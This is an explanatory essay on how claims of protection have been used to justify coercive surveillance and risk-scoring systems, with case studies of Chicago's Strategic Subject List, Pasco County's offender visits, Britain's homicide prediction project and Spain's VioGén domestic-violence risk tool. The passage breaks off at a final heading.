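# How protection and care have been used to justify coercive and surveillance AI

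## What does it mean to justify surveillance or force as protection?

Governments and companies often justify AI systems that watch, rank, confine or target people by saying that the systems protect crime victims, children, migrants at sea, civilians in a war, or the people being watched. Chicago police used the same risk scores to steer people toward social services and to "enhance prosecution" of repeat offenders, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*. Whether a system protects anyone is a factual question. Some systems do roughly what their makers promised, some help one group while exposing another to arrest or worse, and some help nobody.

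Benevolent framing means presenting a system mainly as protection, care or rescue when it also watches, restricts or harms people. The framing need not be a lie. It often relies on a pleasant word, as Safa argues in *'Smart' (or Machiavellian?) surveillance* by inviting readers to imagine how they would react if vendors sold "Machiavellian" cameras instead of "smart" ones. Coercive deployment means using a system that people cannot refuse and that can lead to arrest, detention, removal from a country, loss of access to something they need, or death. A fitness tracker collects intimate data, but its wearer can take it off, unlike someone under a court order to wear an ankle monitor.

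A protective claim is a statement that a system will prevent a named harm to a named group by a stated method. Testing one requires knowing who the system protects, from what, how, and who bears the burden. Official language often omits some of this. In St. Paul, Minnesota, several agencies, including the police department and the public schools, agreed to collect and share data on young people to build tools that would predict which of them were "at risk". The sociologist Ruha Benjamin describes the episode in a recorded talk, Data & Society's *Race After Technology*. The group is clear, but the harm is not specified, since a teenager can be at risk of being shot, of dropping out or of committing a crime, and each calls for a different response. The method is also missing, since flagging a teenager might lead to tutoring or to a police visit. The burden would fall on the young people whose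 data passed between their school and the police. More than 20 local organisations formed a coalition against the plan in 2017, and the city eventually dissolved the agreement.

Protective claims take four common forms:

- The system protects the public, as when a government issues digital identity numbers to combat terrorism.
- It protects a third party, as when police use face recognition to identify abused children.
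- It protects the person it monitors, as the St. Paul agencies said of "at-risk" youth.
- It replaces something harsher, as when an app tracks people awaiting trial who would otherwise sit in jail.

Different claims of protection can go wrong in different ways. When police search millions of faces to find one child, the child benefits, but everyone else in the database risks being mistakenly matched. When the monitored person is also the supposed beneficiary, officials can treat a refusal as another sign that the person needs help. A claim that surveillance or force replaces something harsher holds only if the harsher thing would otherwise have happened, and the people making the claim seldom try to show that.

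### Care and control

The mixture of help and restraint is much older than AI. "Surveillance" comes from the French for watching over, which describes both a parent with a child and a guard with a prisoner. David Lyon, a sociologist at Queen's University in Canada, has argued for decades that scholars should consider both senses. In *The Electronic Eye* (1994), he wrote that surveillance "often shows two faces", citing the Canadian Social Insurance Number. The state uses the number to track people, but the same computer system ensures that they receive unemployment benefits, so a person who drops out of the database escapes the tracking but loses the benefits.

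Lyon defines surveillance just as broadly, as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details", which may be for influence, management, protection or direction. In *Surveillance*, Lyon (2022) repeats this definition and adds that surveillance can protect freedom and is about care as well as control. One of the book's historical cases is the seventeenth-century plague town, which the philosopher Michel Foucault made famous. Officials gathered details of the sick so that they could sort the population and treat each group differently. This was both a public health measure and a way of controlling people.

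Lyon asks at what points, and by what criteria, surveillance becomes coercive or inhuman, and when it is harmless or a positive good. These questions have to be asked of each system separately, because a system isn't wrong merely because it watches people, or acceptable merely because its purpose is caring.

The benefits example is limited because the person whom the state tracks through a Social Insurance Number also gets the cheque. In many coercive deployments, one group receives the care and another is controlled. Lyon (2010), in *Surveillance, Power and Everyday Life*, stresses that surveillance sorts people into categories and cites Didier Bigo and Elspeth Guild, who objected to Foucault's picture of a gaze that falls on all citizens equally. In their view, surveillance practices determine who needs to be controlled and who is left free of control. Two people can therefore give honest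 but opposite accounts of the same system.

Benjamin, who teaches at Princeton University, starts from that unequal treatment. In *Race after technology* (2019), she coined the phrase "the New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South. It refers to new technologies that reproduce existing inequities but that people promote and see as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier era. Chapter 5 lists four kinds of design that do this: engineered inequity, default discrimination, coded exposure and technological benevolence. Technological benevolence covers attempts to fix a bias or an injustice that end up doing the opposite.

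One example in Benjamin's talk is Promise, a start-up backed by the rapper Jay-Z. Supporters called it a "decarceration" company because it addressed the problem of people sitting in jail before trial. Its product tracks those people through an app and GPS monitoring. Benjamin thinks this makes it easier to lock them up again, and calls Promise "dangerous and insidious precisely because it's packaged as social betterment". According to AI and Faith's review of the book, some critics have likened the product to digital shackles.

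There is still a serious case for electronic monitoring. Its advocates say that it improves community safety and lets people live and work outside prison. *Discriminatory data*, a review in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, presents this position before asking who stores the tracking data and who can see it. For someone who would otherwise spend months in a cell, an app is plainly better. Benjamin argues that kindly packaging lowers people's guard and that the app sends more people back to jail. The first claim seems plausible, but confirming the second would require figures on who returned and why.

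In an interview with Hesselbein (2025), Benjamin still applied the idea of the New Jim Code to coercive settings, giving as examples the surveillance that young people meet in their schools and neighbourhoods. Benjamin also said that naming such harms is a first step toward organising against them. The term was meant as a tool for campaigners as much as for scholars, which is a reason to use it to find cases worth examining and to look elsewhere for proof that a given system does harm.

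### Why motive settles little

Officials or executives who justify surveillance or force as protection are sometimes using it as a pretext for something else, such as political control or a contract. In cases of sincere error, they do want to protect people, but the system fails to do so or hurts someone along the way. Mixed purpose is probably more common than either, because an agency contains many people. A social worker may want a risk score to decide which homes to visit with an offer of help, while a prosecutor in the same building wants it for sentencing.

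Well-meant mistakes can do harm on a large scale. Benjamin's talk describes a health care algorithm, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, that affected millions of American patients. Its designers used past spending to predict who needed extra care. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, partly due to systemic racism, the algorithm underestimated their needs. Had the predictions been based on actual need, more than twice as many Black patients would have entered programmes meant to keep them out of hospital. The algorithm did not explicitly consider race, and Benjamin concludes that indifference to social reality can do more harm than malice.

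Surveillance adopted for control can also protect people. A police force that buys face recognition because it wants more power over a neighbourhood may still use it to find a missing child.

Motive does matter for assigning blame, and it helps predict what an operator will do when protection and control conflict. In early drafts of the book, Benjamin dismissed intention altogether, tired of being asked whether programmers "intend to be racist". A colleague, Tamara Nopper, objected that nobody designs anything without intending something. Benjamin now looks for other intentions, especially the pursuit of profit, without requiring anyone to have meant harm.

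In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that federal agents had not conducted a search when they tapped the telephones of people selling alcohol during Prohibition, because the agents had not trespassed on anyone's property (National Constitution Center). Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that people should be "most on our guard to protect liberty when the Government's purposes are beneficent", since the greatest dangers come from "men of zeal, well meaning but without understanding" (Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2013). The Court later agreed with Brandeis about wiretapping, in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Brandeis's warning gives a reason to think that fewer people will check a well-meant programme than a cynical one, but not that the well-meant programme is more likely to fail.

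### Rare dangers and wrong flags

Many protective systems search a large population for a few dangerous or endangered people. Whether such a search can work depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of people checked who are dangerous or endangered.

Suppose that 10 people in a population of 1,000,000 are dangerous, and that a test flags 99% of dangerous people and 1% of everyone else. It will probably flag all 10, but it will also flag about 10,000 people who are not dangerous (false positives). Only about 1 in 1,000 of the people flagged will be dangerous.

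In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the test catches and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}$$

When *p* is tiny, the right-hand term of the denominator is much larger than the rest. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, still leaves about 1,000 wrong flags for 10 right ones. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 100,000. The original test, with its 1% false positive rate, does far better where the danger is common. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are dangerous, it would flag 99 correctly and 9 wrongly.

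So a vendor's statement that a system is "99% accurate" is, by itself, very weak evidence that the system is useful. A program that never flagged anyone would be useless, yet it would be right about 99.999% of the people in the first example.

Screening can still be useful. The imaginary test has narrowed the search from a million people to ten thousand, and a careful second check might find the real cases among them. The harm depends on what happens to the ten thousand in the meantime. The errors would be a nuisance if a nurse phoned each person, but they would be the main effect of the programme if armed police visited instead. Benjamin mentions an automated system in Michigan that flagged up to 40,000 people for unemployment fraud and was wrong in 93% of cases, and people went bankrupt. Such a figure could come from a low base rate, a bad test or both, but the cause makes little difference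 to the person accused.

### What else a protective claim has to survive

Function creep is the spread of a system or its data to uses beyond the one that justified it. Lyon gives the example of shopkeepers who install ceiling cameras against shoplifters and then find them useful for watching the staff. Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in the proper work of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The change is imperceptible because each extension looks like a small step from the last, so nobody stops to ask whether the whole has become a different kind of system. Even if the new use is defensible, it has to be justified separately from the original one.

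A recent case shows how hard it can be to distinguish function creep from the fear of it. In February 2026 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, a feature that "uses AI to help families find lost dogs" through a network of outdoor cameras, as the German broadcaster DW reported. Many viewers thought it could become a system for finding people. After the outcry Ring ended a partnership with Flock Safety, a police surveillance company, although Search Party had nothing to do with Flock, according to Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm is a bad idea* (2026). In an internal email that later leaked, Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, described the feature as launched "first for finding dogs" and hoped to "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Ring confirmed the email but said that Search Party does not process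 human biometrics or track people, according to Particle.news' *Leaked Email Reveals Ring's Broader 'Search Party' Plans Following Flock Safety Cancellation*. The email is good evidence of an ambition to expand the feature's use, but it does not show that this expansion has happened.

Even a system that sticks to its purpose has to do better than what would have happened without it. Safa reports that one American police operation with face recognition identified hundreds of abused children and their abusers in three weeks. The benefit may well be large, but measuring it would require knowing how many of those children investigators would have identified anyway, and how much later. This comparison is especially important when a system is said to replace something harsher. If a county puts 1,000 defendants on a tracking app and 900 of them would otherwise have been in jail, the app has spared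 most of them detention. But if 900 would have gone home unmonitored, the county has mainly put more people under surveillance, which criminologists call net-widening.

When a court reviews an intrusion on someone's rights, it typically tests for proportionality by asking whether the measure is suitable for its aim, whether it is necessary or a milder one would do, and whether the burden is excessive for what it achieves. Suitability depends on evidence that the system protects people, and necessity requires a comparison with the alternatives. The ten thousand wrong flags matter to the last question, because a burden that is tolerable for ten guilty people may be indefensible for everyone else the system flags. In the law of war, proportionality has a narrower meaning. Commanders must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military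 advantage they anticipate, so an attack can be lawful even when they know it will kill civilians.

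## Did police risk lists help the people they named?

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began scoring people on their chance of being involved in a shooting within the next 18 months, as either the victim or the shooter. It called the scores the Strategic Subject List. The department received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the scores and a later replacement, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The department presented the scores as protective, claiming that police could use them to find people at risk and connect them with social services in time.

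Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model. The department sent them records without names, they calculated the scores, and the department matched the results back to individuals. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version, which used only two facts about each person: how many first-degree and how many second-degree links they had to homicide victims. If police had arrested Adam with Ben, and someone later killed Ben, Adam had a first-degree link. If police had arrested Adam with Carl, and Carl with Ben, Adam had a second-degree link. The model added up these links over five years, giving recent ones more weight, and the estimated risk rose faster and faster as the count grew. For some people with many links, the estimate was thousands of times the general public's risk. Such high figures were probably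 an artifact of the curve, and the developers capped them at "500+".

The first version estimated only a person's risk of dying in a homicide, so in principle it listed likely victims.

By version 5 the model had eight inputs. Two were the number of times the person had been the victim of a shooting and the number of times they had been the victim of an aggravated battery or assault. The other six were age at latest arrest, arrests for violence, arrests for weapons, arrests for drugs, gang affiliation, and the recent trend in the person's involvement in crime. Younger people scored higher. The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018.

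Someone who had been shot but never arrested could not have a score, even though a driver arrested for speeding could. The department told the Inspector General that victims, unlike arrestees, had no identification number in its records. The exclusion was odd because the programme was meant to protect people from being shot, and its model counted past gunshot wounds as a sign of future danger. Of the 405 people who died in Chicago homicides in the year from March 2013, 85 had no criminal record, so no list of arrestees could have included them.

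### Where the scores went

The police offered help through a programme called Custom Notifications, which aimed to identify people at risk and put them in touch with social support. The score was one of several grounds for a referral. But under the department's own order, a person who received a notification could face harsher charges after any later arrest, even if they had never been convicted of anything.

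The Chicago Office of Inspector General documented several other uses of the scores and the list. District commanders could use the score as one of ten criteria for choosing repeat offenders for a joint programme with prosecutors, which sought "enhanced prosecution" to detain, convict and imprison them. The department named the list as one of four technical components of its gang strategy, which included operations against gang members and their associates. From March 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, which outside agencies could read.

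Senior police staff wrongly told the inspectors that no outside agency had access to the scores. The Cook County Sheriff's Office had obtained them under a 2015 agreement, prosecutors sometimes received records that included them, and emails to the mayor's office about the previous day's shootings sometimes mentioned whether a victim or suspect had a score. At least one use was benign: the sheriff used the scores for a voluntary programme that taught conflict resolution and anger management to people in custody. Staff at the outside agencies said they had received no guidelines on how to use the scores.

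Many officers misunderstood the list. One district commander guessed about 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were. In the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. A bureau chief and several commanders believed, contrary to written directives, that the scores were only for Custom Notifications. All sworn personnel could look up anyone's score, and nobody monitored what they did with it.

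The scores were also out of date, because the department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. During that time, people who stayed out of trouble kept their old score, and people arrested for the first time had none. A small share of the records had obvious errors, such as crimes dated after the person's death. More seriously, the model counted arrests that had ended in an acquittal or in no charge. The inspectors established what the rules allowed but did not count how many people faced harsher charges because of a score.

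### What happened to the first 426 people

On 26 March 2013 police headquarters sent district commanders a list of 426 names. Headquarters had planned to include the 20 highest-scoring people in each district plus everyone at "500+", but its staff changed some of the names based on their own intelligence. The department would not choose names at random, which would have allowed the cleanest test, but the changes left off some high-scoring people whom Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, could use for comparison.

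The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrests, police contacts and risk score. After weighting, this comparison group provided as much statistical information as about 273 people. The researchers then compared what happened to the listed people and the comparison group over a year.

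The study found no evidence that being listed made people less likely to become victims of a shooting or a homicide, though it could not rule out a benefit. Three of the 426 people listed died in homicides that year. The estimated odds of becoming a shooting victim were about 20% lower for people on the list, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Based on the study's standard error, the true effect could have been anything from a cut of about 63% to a rise of about 75%. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list came out. The researchers found a similar or larger fall when they treated each of the six months before as the release date, so the decline had started earlier.

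Saunders and colleagues found that listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on only nine listed people and five in the comparison group, and its margin of error runs from about 1.2 times to almost 7. It was also the only clear difference among the five outcomes they tested, so it should be read with some caution.

The police's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If that is right, the list may have helped solve some shootings, which benefits the public and those victims. It would also mean that police used a list of likely victims to look for likely culprits. Alternatively, extra police attention may have pushed some people into violence. The researchers thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, partly because they had the date of the shooting for only five of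 the nine arrests.

Hardly anyone on the list received an offer of help. In one of the city's 22 police districts, the commander or a deputy visited listed people or their families with someone from a nonprofit that coordinates services for former offenders. The visitors told the person about the heightened risk of being killed. These visits reached less than 5% of the list, about 20 people at most, and the researchers could not find out whether any of them later received services.

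Elsewhere, commanders mostly told officers to contact listed people, either by visiting their homes or by approaching them on sight. Officers did so, and listed people were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have at least one "contact card", the form that records an encounter with police. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where senior officers hold commanders to account, and nobody mentioned the list in over two-thirds of them. When senior officers did give advice, one suggestion was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and look for ways to detain them for longer.

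The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, in its database of policing studies, *Individuals*, rates the evaluation as rigorous and its result as "no evidence of effect". The rating is fair, but the study tested what happens when police put people on a list and visit them more often. It could not show whether help works, because so few people were offered help.

### The department's reply

When RAND published its results, the department announced that it was already using version 5, which was a reasonable reply on accuracy. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later model were involved in gun violence over 18 months. Of the 426 people on the first list, 6.8% were victims of a shooting or were arrested for one within a year. The two figures cover different periods and may not count the same things, but the improvement looks substantial. The department and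 the institute also said that newer lists showed each person's risk factors, so officers could choose a suitable response. The first list had not separated people who were dangerous from people who were in danger, for instance because of addiction or gambling.

But the reply was a weak defence of the programme. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5, even though federal money was available to evaluate versions 5 and 6. Better predictions also would not have fixed the pilot's main problem, which was that officers received names but almost no guidance on what to do about them.

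In January 2019 the department switched to the sixth version, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, which left out drug arrests and gang affiliation and sorted people into broad tiers instead of giving each a number. Both changes probably made it fairer, but it still treated an arrest as proof of a crime. By March 2019 it covered 313,513 people. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, shortly after the federal grant ended. It had never obtained the algorithm from the institute, so it could not have continued without the institute's help. Custom Notifications continued with referrals from other sources, and the rule about harsher charges remained.

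### The case for a list

The argument for trying risk lists is serious because shootings are concentrated among few people. Chicago has well over two million residents, but in the year after the pilot began, roughly 18,000 people linked to a homicide victim through co-arrests made up about one in six of the city's homicide victims. A programme that reached those people with an effective intervention could save many lives while leaving more than 99% of residents alone.

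The criminologist Richard Berk has argued that flagging a harmless person is likely to do less damage than missing a future offender. Saunders and colleagues reply that this depends on what the flag leads to. Even on the Chicago list, only three of 426 people died in a homicide that year, so nearly everyone who received a warning would have survived without it. For Berk's argument to hold, the response to a flag would therefore have to be gentler than police visits and tougher charges.

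The best evidence for intervening with a small number of people comes from focused deterrence. In these programmes, police and their partners warn members of violent groups in person that further shootings will bring quick punishment. The fuller versions also offer help to anyone who wants out. Anthony Braga and David Weisburd reviewed the evaluations in 2012 and found the approach promising for reducing crime and violence in the surrounding community. But almost all of those studies measured crime in an area and did not follow the people police had approached, so they are better evidence that neighbourhoods became safer than that the targeted people did.

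Chicago adopted focused deterrence's idea of concentrating on a few people but left out most of its other elements. In focused deterrence, police and community members personally choose people they know to be active in a violent group. Chicago used a model that selected people based on whom they had once been arrested with, and some were neither under court supervision nor known to be especially active in crime. Threatening such a person with punishment for the next shooting makes little sense. Focused deterrence also depends on telling people why police have singled them out and what they can do about it, but outside one district Chicago had no standard message or offer.

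### Pasco County's visits

In 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began a programme called Intelligence-Led Policing. It kept a list of "prolific offenders" and a separate list of schoolchildren it considered at risk. When residents sued, the office denied that this was predictive policing. It said the programme relied on a person's criminal history or a student's at-risk status, and that both lists were "focused on serving our community" (Insurance Journal, 2021). In that statement, the office did not specify a harm or explain how the lists would prevent one.

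The children's list was an Excel spreadsheet, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*. Deputies graded students on what had happened to them as well as what they had done, so a child's misfortunes could count towards a prediction that the child would become a criminal.

Deputies repeatedly visited people on the offender list. Reporters counted more than 12,500 checks, according to an article carried by Brewminate. Robert Jones said deputies came to his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016. According to his account in FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, they arrested his teenage son 16 times and Jones himself six times, once over long grass and once over the numbers on the side of his rented house. A former deputy said the orders were to "make their lives miserable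 until they move or sue". The quotation comes from the Institute for Justice (2021), the law firm that represented Jones and three other residents, so it is one side's evidence. But body camera footage also shows deputies threatening families with citations for code violations, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

The four residents sued in federal court in March 2021, arguing that the programme violated their freedom of association, their protection from unreasonable searches and their right to due process. The sheriff fought the case for more than three years and settled in December 2024, just before trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the plaintiffs' law firm, reports that he admitted the programme had led to repeated constitutional violations and promised never to resume it. Under American law, a police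 officer, like any other visitor, has implied permission to walk up to a front door and knock. The sheriff's office conceded that its checks had gone beyond that permission.

A fund run for Florida sheriffs paid the $105,000 settlement, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. Because there was no trial, no jury decided disputed details such as how often deputies visited Jones. Southern Legal Counsel, which brought a separate suit, says a Florida appeals court ruled that the office had broken state law by withholding records about the programme.

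Pasco is the clearest of these cases because the intervention itself caused the harm. Even with a far more accurate list, the same deputies would have written the same tickets. Officers in Chicago had too little idea what to do with the names, but if the former deputy is right, the policy in Pasco was to make people leave.

### Britain's homicide prediction project

The British government's project did not reach the stage of home visits. In 2021 the prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether better data sharing with police could help the probation service judge who would commit serious violence. Computing's *Government's 'murder prediction' tool is based on 'racist' data* reported that officials called the work the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The ministry intended the project to benefit the public and treated the people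 whose data it analysed as a possible danger. In a reply to a freedom of information request, the Ministry of Justice (2023) said that the work would "ultimately contribute to protecting the public via better analysis".

The campaign group Statewatch obtained internal documents and made the project widely known in April 2025. The ministry's agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, according to Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*. Statewatch says these people included victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects, and that the data covered mental health, addiction, self-harm, suicide and disability. The ministry had written that it expected such "health markers" to have "significant predictive power".

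The ministry disputes part of this. It said in 2023 that it acquired police data only for people with at least one conviction and a full probation risk assessment, and after the story broke it denied using data on people without convictions, according to The Decoder's *NGO warns against British murder prediction system*. But someone with a conviction can also have been a victim of crime or have harmed themselves, so the ministry could be right about who was in the data even if Statewatch is right about how sensitive it was.

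The final figures partly support the ministry. In *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) report that the study covered 274,811 convicted people and that the two police forces that took part had data on only about 8% of them, some 23,000. They say the forces shared much less than expected because of rules on how long police may keep records. This doesn't settle whether Greater Manchester Police at some stage handed over data on other people that the ministry then left out.

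The researchers tested whether what officials knew about each person on 1 January 2015 predicted a conviction for serious non-sexual violence over the next nine years. About 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women had such a conviction. When the best model flagged someone, it was right about one time in five for men and one in 15 for women. On data the model had not seen, the figure for women fell to about one in 22.

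The model's overall accuracy was 93.5% for men on the unseen data, but a program that flagged nobody would have been correct for 95.5% of them. This is an example of the base-rate problem. The figures may understate the model's accuracy, because the riskiest people were already under supervision, which could have prevented some of the violence it predicted. Even so, a flag of this kind would be a poor reason to restrict someone's freedom, though it might justify a closer look by a probation officer.

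The sensitive data were of little use. Setchi and colleagues found no evidence that adding local police records improved the ministry's predictions, although they had too few records to be sure. No health variable was among the 100 most useful predictors for men, but psychological problems, including depression, ranked eighth for women. The best predictors were age (for men), past offences and violence in prison, which the ministry already had on file. The new modelling technique barely beat the older one, scoring 0.139 against 0.137 for men on a measure where random guessing would score 0.045.

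Statewatch also objected that predictions built on police data would reproduce racial bias, and cited earlier ministry research that found existing tools less accurate for Black offenders. The new study reports similar rates of wrong flags across ethnic groups, but only after adjusting for differences in age and in how often people reoffended. Before that adjustment, some groups may well have been wrongly flagged more often than others.

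The ministry has said throughout that this was research and that the scores would not affect any individual. The documents Statewatch obtained refer to "future operationalisation", which suggests some officials had a practical tool in mind. When campaigners asked again about the project's purpose and future uses, the Ministry of Justice (2024) refused to give a new answer because too little had changed. It added that nobody had carried out an internal review.

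The ministry published the results of the completed study on 16 December 2025. The project had not become a working system, and the report says it has no immediate effect on operations. But its recommendations include adding prison behaviour to the risk scores that probation staff already use and encouraging police forces to develop their own predictive tools for people with convictions. The European Union's ban on some kinds of individual crime prediction does not bind British police. If a force builds such a tool, the ministry's study will be evidence about how well it might predict violence, but not about whether acting on its predictions would prevent violence.

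## Can a police risk score protect victims of domestic violence?

When a man in Spain attacks or threatens his partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. Chicago's officers received names with almost no guidance, but VioGén ties each level of risk to measures that police must carry out. Police know which woman is in danger, from whom, and what they must do about it, so the claim to protect her is unusually complete. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior writes on its web page *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* that VioGén "transforms scientific evidence into protection".

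The ministry launched VioGén in July 2007. It had 106,553 active cases at the end of November 2026, according to Europa Press' *VioGén registra 106.553 casos activos por violencia de género* (2026). Each case links one woman to one man, so a woman abused by two men has two cases. Catalonia and the Basque Country run their own police systems, which exchange data with VioGén.

### From the report to the protection

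A case usually begins when a woman goes to the police, but officers must open one whenever they have good reason to suspect this kind of violence, even if she makes no complaint. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets out the current rules. An officer, not the woman, fills in a questionnaire about the present and past violence, the man, and the circumstances of the woman and her children. The officer is supposed to check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents, and marks each warning sign "yes", "no" or "not known". The officer must complete a first assessment before the woman leaves the police station, and has up to 72 hours to improve it.

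The software then combines the answers and assigns one of four risk levels. It uses no machine learning, and new cases do not change the cut-offs between levels. Officers can raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't cover, but they cannot lower it. Some combinations of answers also trigger a warning that the violence could become lethal, and the software recommends that the court order a further expert assessment.

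Each level keeps the measures of the level below and adds more. The case counts in this table come from Región Digital's *Extremadura registra 3.046 casos activos por violencia de género* (2026), and the measures and deadlines from the ministry's instruction.

| Level | Active cases, end of November 2026 | Main police measures | Routine reassessment within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,479 | Contact numbers, safety advice, an alarm app, calls or visits | 60 days with a court order in force, 90 without |
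| Medium | 16,115 | Occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's schools; an escort to court if needed; checks that he obeys court orders | 30 days |
| High | 937 | Frequent random surveillance of the man; a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | 22 | Permanent protection in person; intensive control of the man's movements | 72 hours |

Officers first reassess cases above low risk within 15 days of the original assessment. If the woman makes a new complaint or the man breaches a court order, they start again with the full questionnaire. They can close a low-risk case if they have contacted the woman at least once, no court order is in force, and they see no objective conditions for another attack.

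These measures restrict people as well as protect them. Police can watch a man before any court has convicted him. A woman can end her own protection by repeatedly and explicitly declining it, but only if her risk level is low or medium and no court order is in force.

### The 2025 revision

Police moved to new software, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and new rules took effect on 1 July 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). The rules replaced six earlier instructions and set out when police should keep a complex case under supervision for a while before closing it. By October 2025, police had 6,291 cases under supervision (Ministerio del Interior, *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género*, 2025).

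The most telling change was the removal of a fifth level below "low", called "risk not appreciated", which was meant to describe a woman in no more danger than the general population. The ministry acknowledged that the name fitted badly, since some women at that level suffered further assaults, a few of them potentially serious. "Low" now means roughly the risk an average known victim faces. The new label is more accurate, but it can protect women only if the police act differently because of it.

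### The women who were killed

By 23 November 2026, partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain that year. In 34 of those cases, nearly three-quarters, no earlier report was on record, according to AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026). The count of reports includes even injury reports and police action that reached a court without a complaint from the woman. No score, however accurate, could have helped these 34 women. Fernando Miró, whose research centre works with the ministry to validate VioGén, told a Spanish newspaper that the system cannot act if women at risk do not report the violence.

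Of the 13 women killed after an earlier report, eight had a restraining order in force, which the man breached. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) presents these deaths as a sign of the limits of police protection. A court had already recognised that the eight women were in danger, so a better prediction would have helped only if it had led police to watch the men more closely.

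Killings are also very rare. Even if all 13 women had been active cases, that would be about one death per 8,000 cases. Police can more realistically use VioGén to rank women by their risk of any further violence, which is much more common, and give the most protection to those at highest risk.

Critics have focused on the deaths of women whom the system rated as lower risk. According to ABC News, Eticas, which audits algorithms, found that 71 women killed by current or former partners between 2003 and 2021 had been rated medium, low or negligible risk, though the ratings can only date from 2007 onwards. Each of these deaths is a reason to examine what the police knew and did. But the total doesn't show that the ratings were uninformative, because so many women are in the lower levels. About 84% of active cases are currently rated low. If women rated medium or above were ten times as likely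 to die as women rated low, about a third of the deaths would still be among those rated low.

National totals are no better as a test. According to the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Noviembre 2025* (2025), Spain recorded 1,337 of these killings between January 2003 and November 2025, or about 58 a year, and 42 of them occurred in the first eleven months of 2025. The recent figure is lower than the average, but VioGén arrived soon after a broad 2004 law against gender violence, and their effects cannot be separated using the totals. The rise from 42 to 47 also does not show that the 2025 revision failed, because yearly numbers this small often move by that much through chance.

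### Who makes the decision?

The instruction states that the police officer decides on the final assessment, whether or not it agrees with the software. But officers kept the software's result in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, which concludes that the decision is effectively left to an algorithm.

That conclusion is plausible but goes a little too far. The officer's answers to the questions determine the risk level, so an officer who thinks a woman is in danger can influence the result without overriding it. Agreeing with the result isn't a fault in itself, but it is harmful if officers stop thinking. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reported that some officers relied on the result blindly and that few had training in gender violence. But if officers' own hunches are less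 accurate than the formula, women are safer when the police follow it.

The alternative to a risk score is officers' own judgment, which has a poor record in England and Wales. Officers there have to predict which domestic abuse cases will lead to serious repeat abuse, with little help beyond a questionnaire that Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier call flawed in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (2026). These predictions are hard to check because a prediction can change what happens next. Suppose an officer rates 100 women as high-risk, and 30 of them would suffer a serious attack without help. If the police prevent 20 of those attacks, they will record only ten. The officer will seem to have been wrong about 90 women rather than 70.

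The officer's response hides part of the outcome, which Grogger and colleagues call a censoring problem. They developed methods to adjust for it, but found that even the adjusted predictions were poor and in some cases less accurate than chance.

They also found evidence that these were real mistakes. Officers seemed to judge cases by how closely they resembled a typical dangerous one, overreact to some information and overlook other facts. Both more and less skilled officers used information that the questionnaire did not capture, but it improved only the more skilled officers' predictions and made the others' worse.

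This study cannot show how accurate VioGén is, and it is also a warning about questionnaires, because the English and Welsh officers had one. But it does make Spain's rule on overrides look sensible. Officers can raise the risk level when they notice something the form misses, but they cannot lower it through carelessness. A mistaken increase wastes police time and may put a man under undeserved surveillance, but a mistaken decrease could leave a woman alone with someone who intends to kill her.

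### Testing whether the protection works

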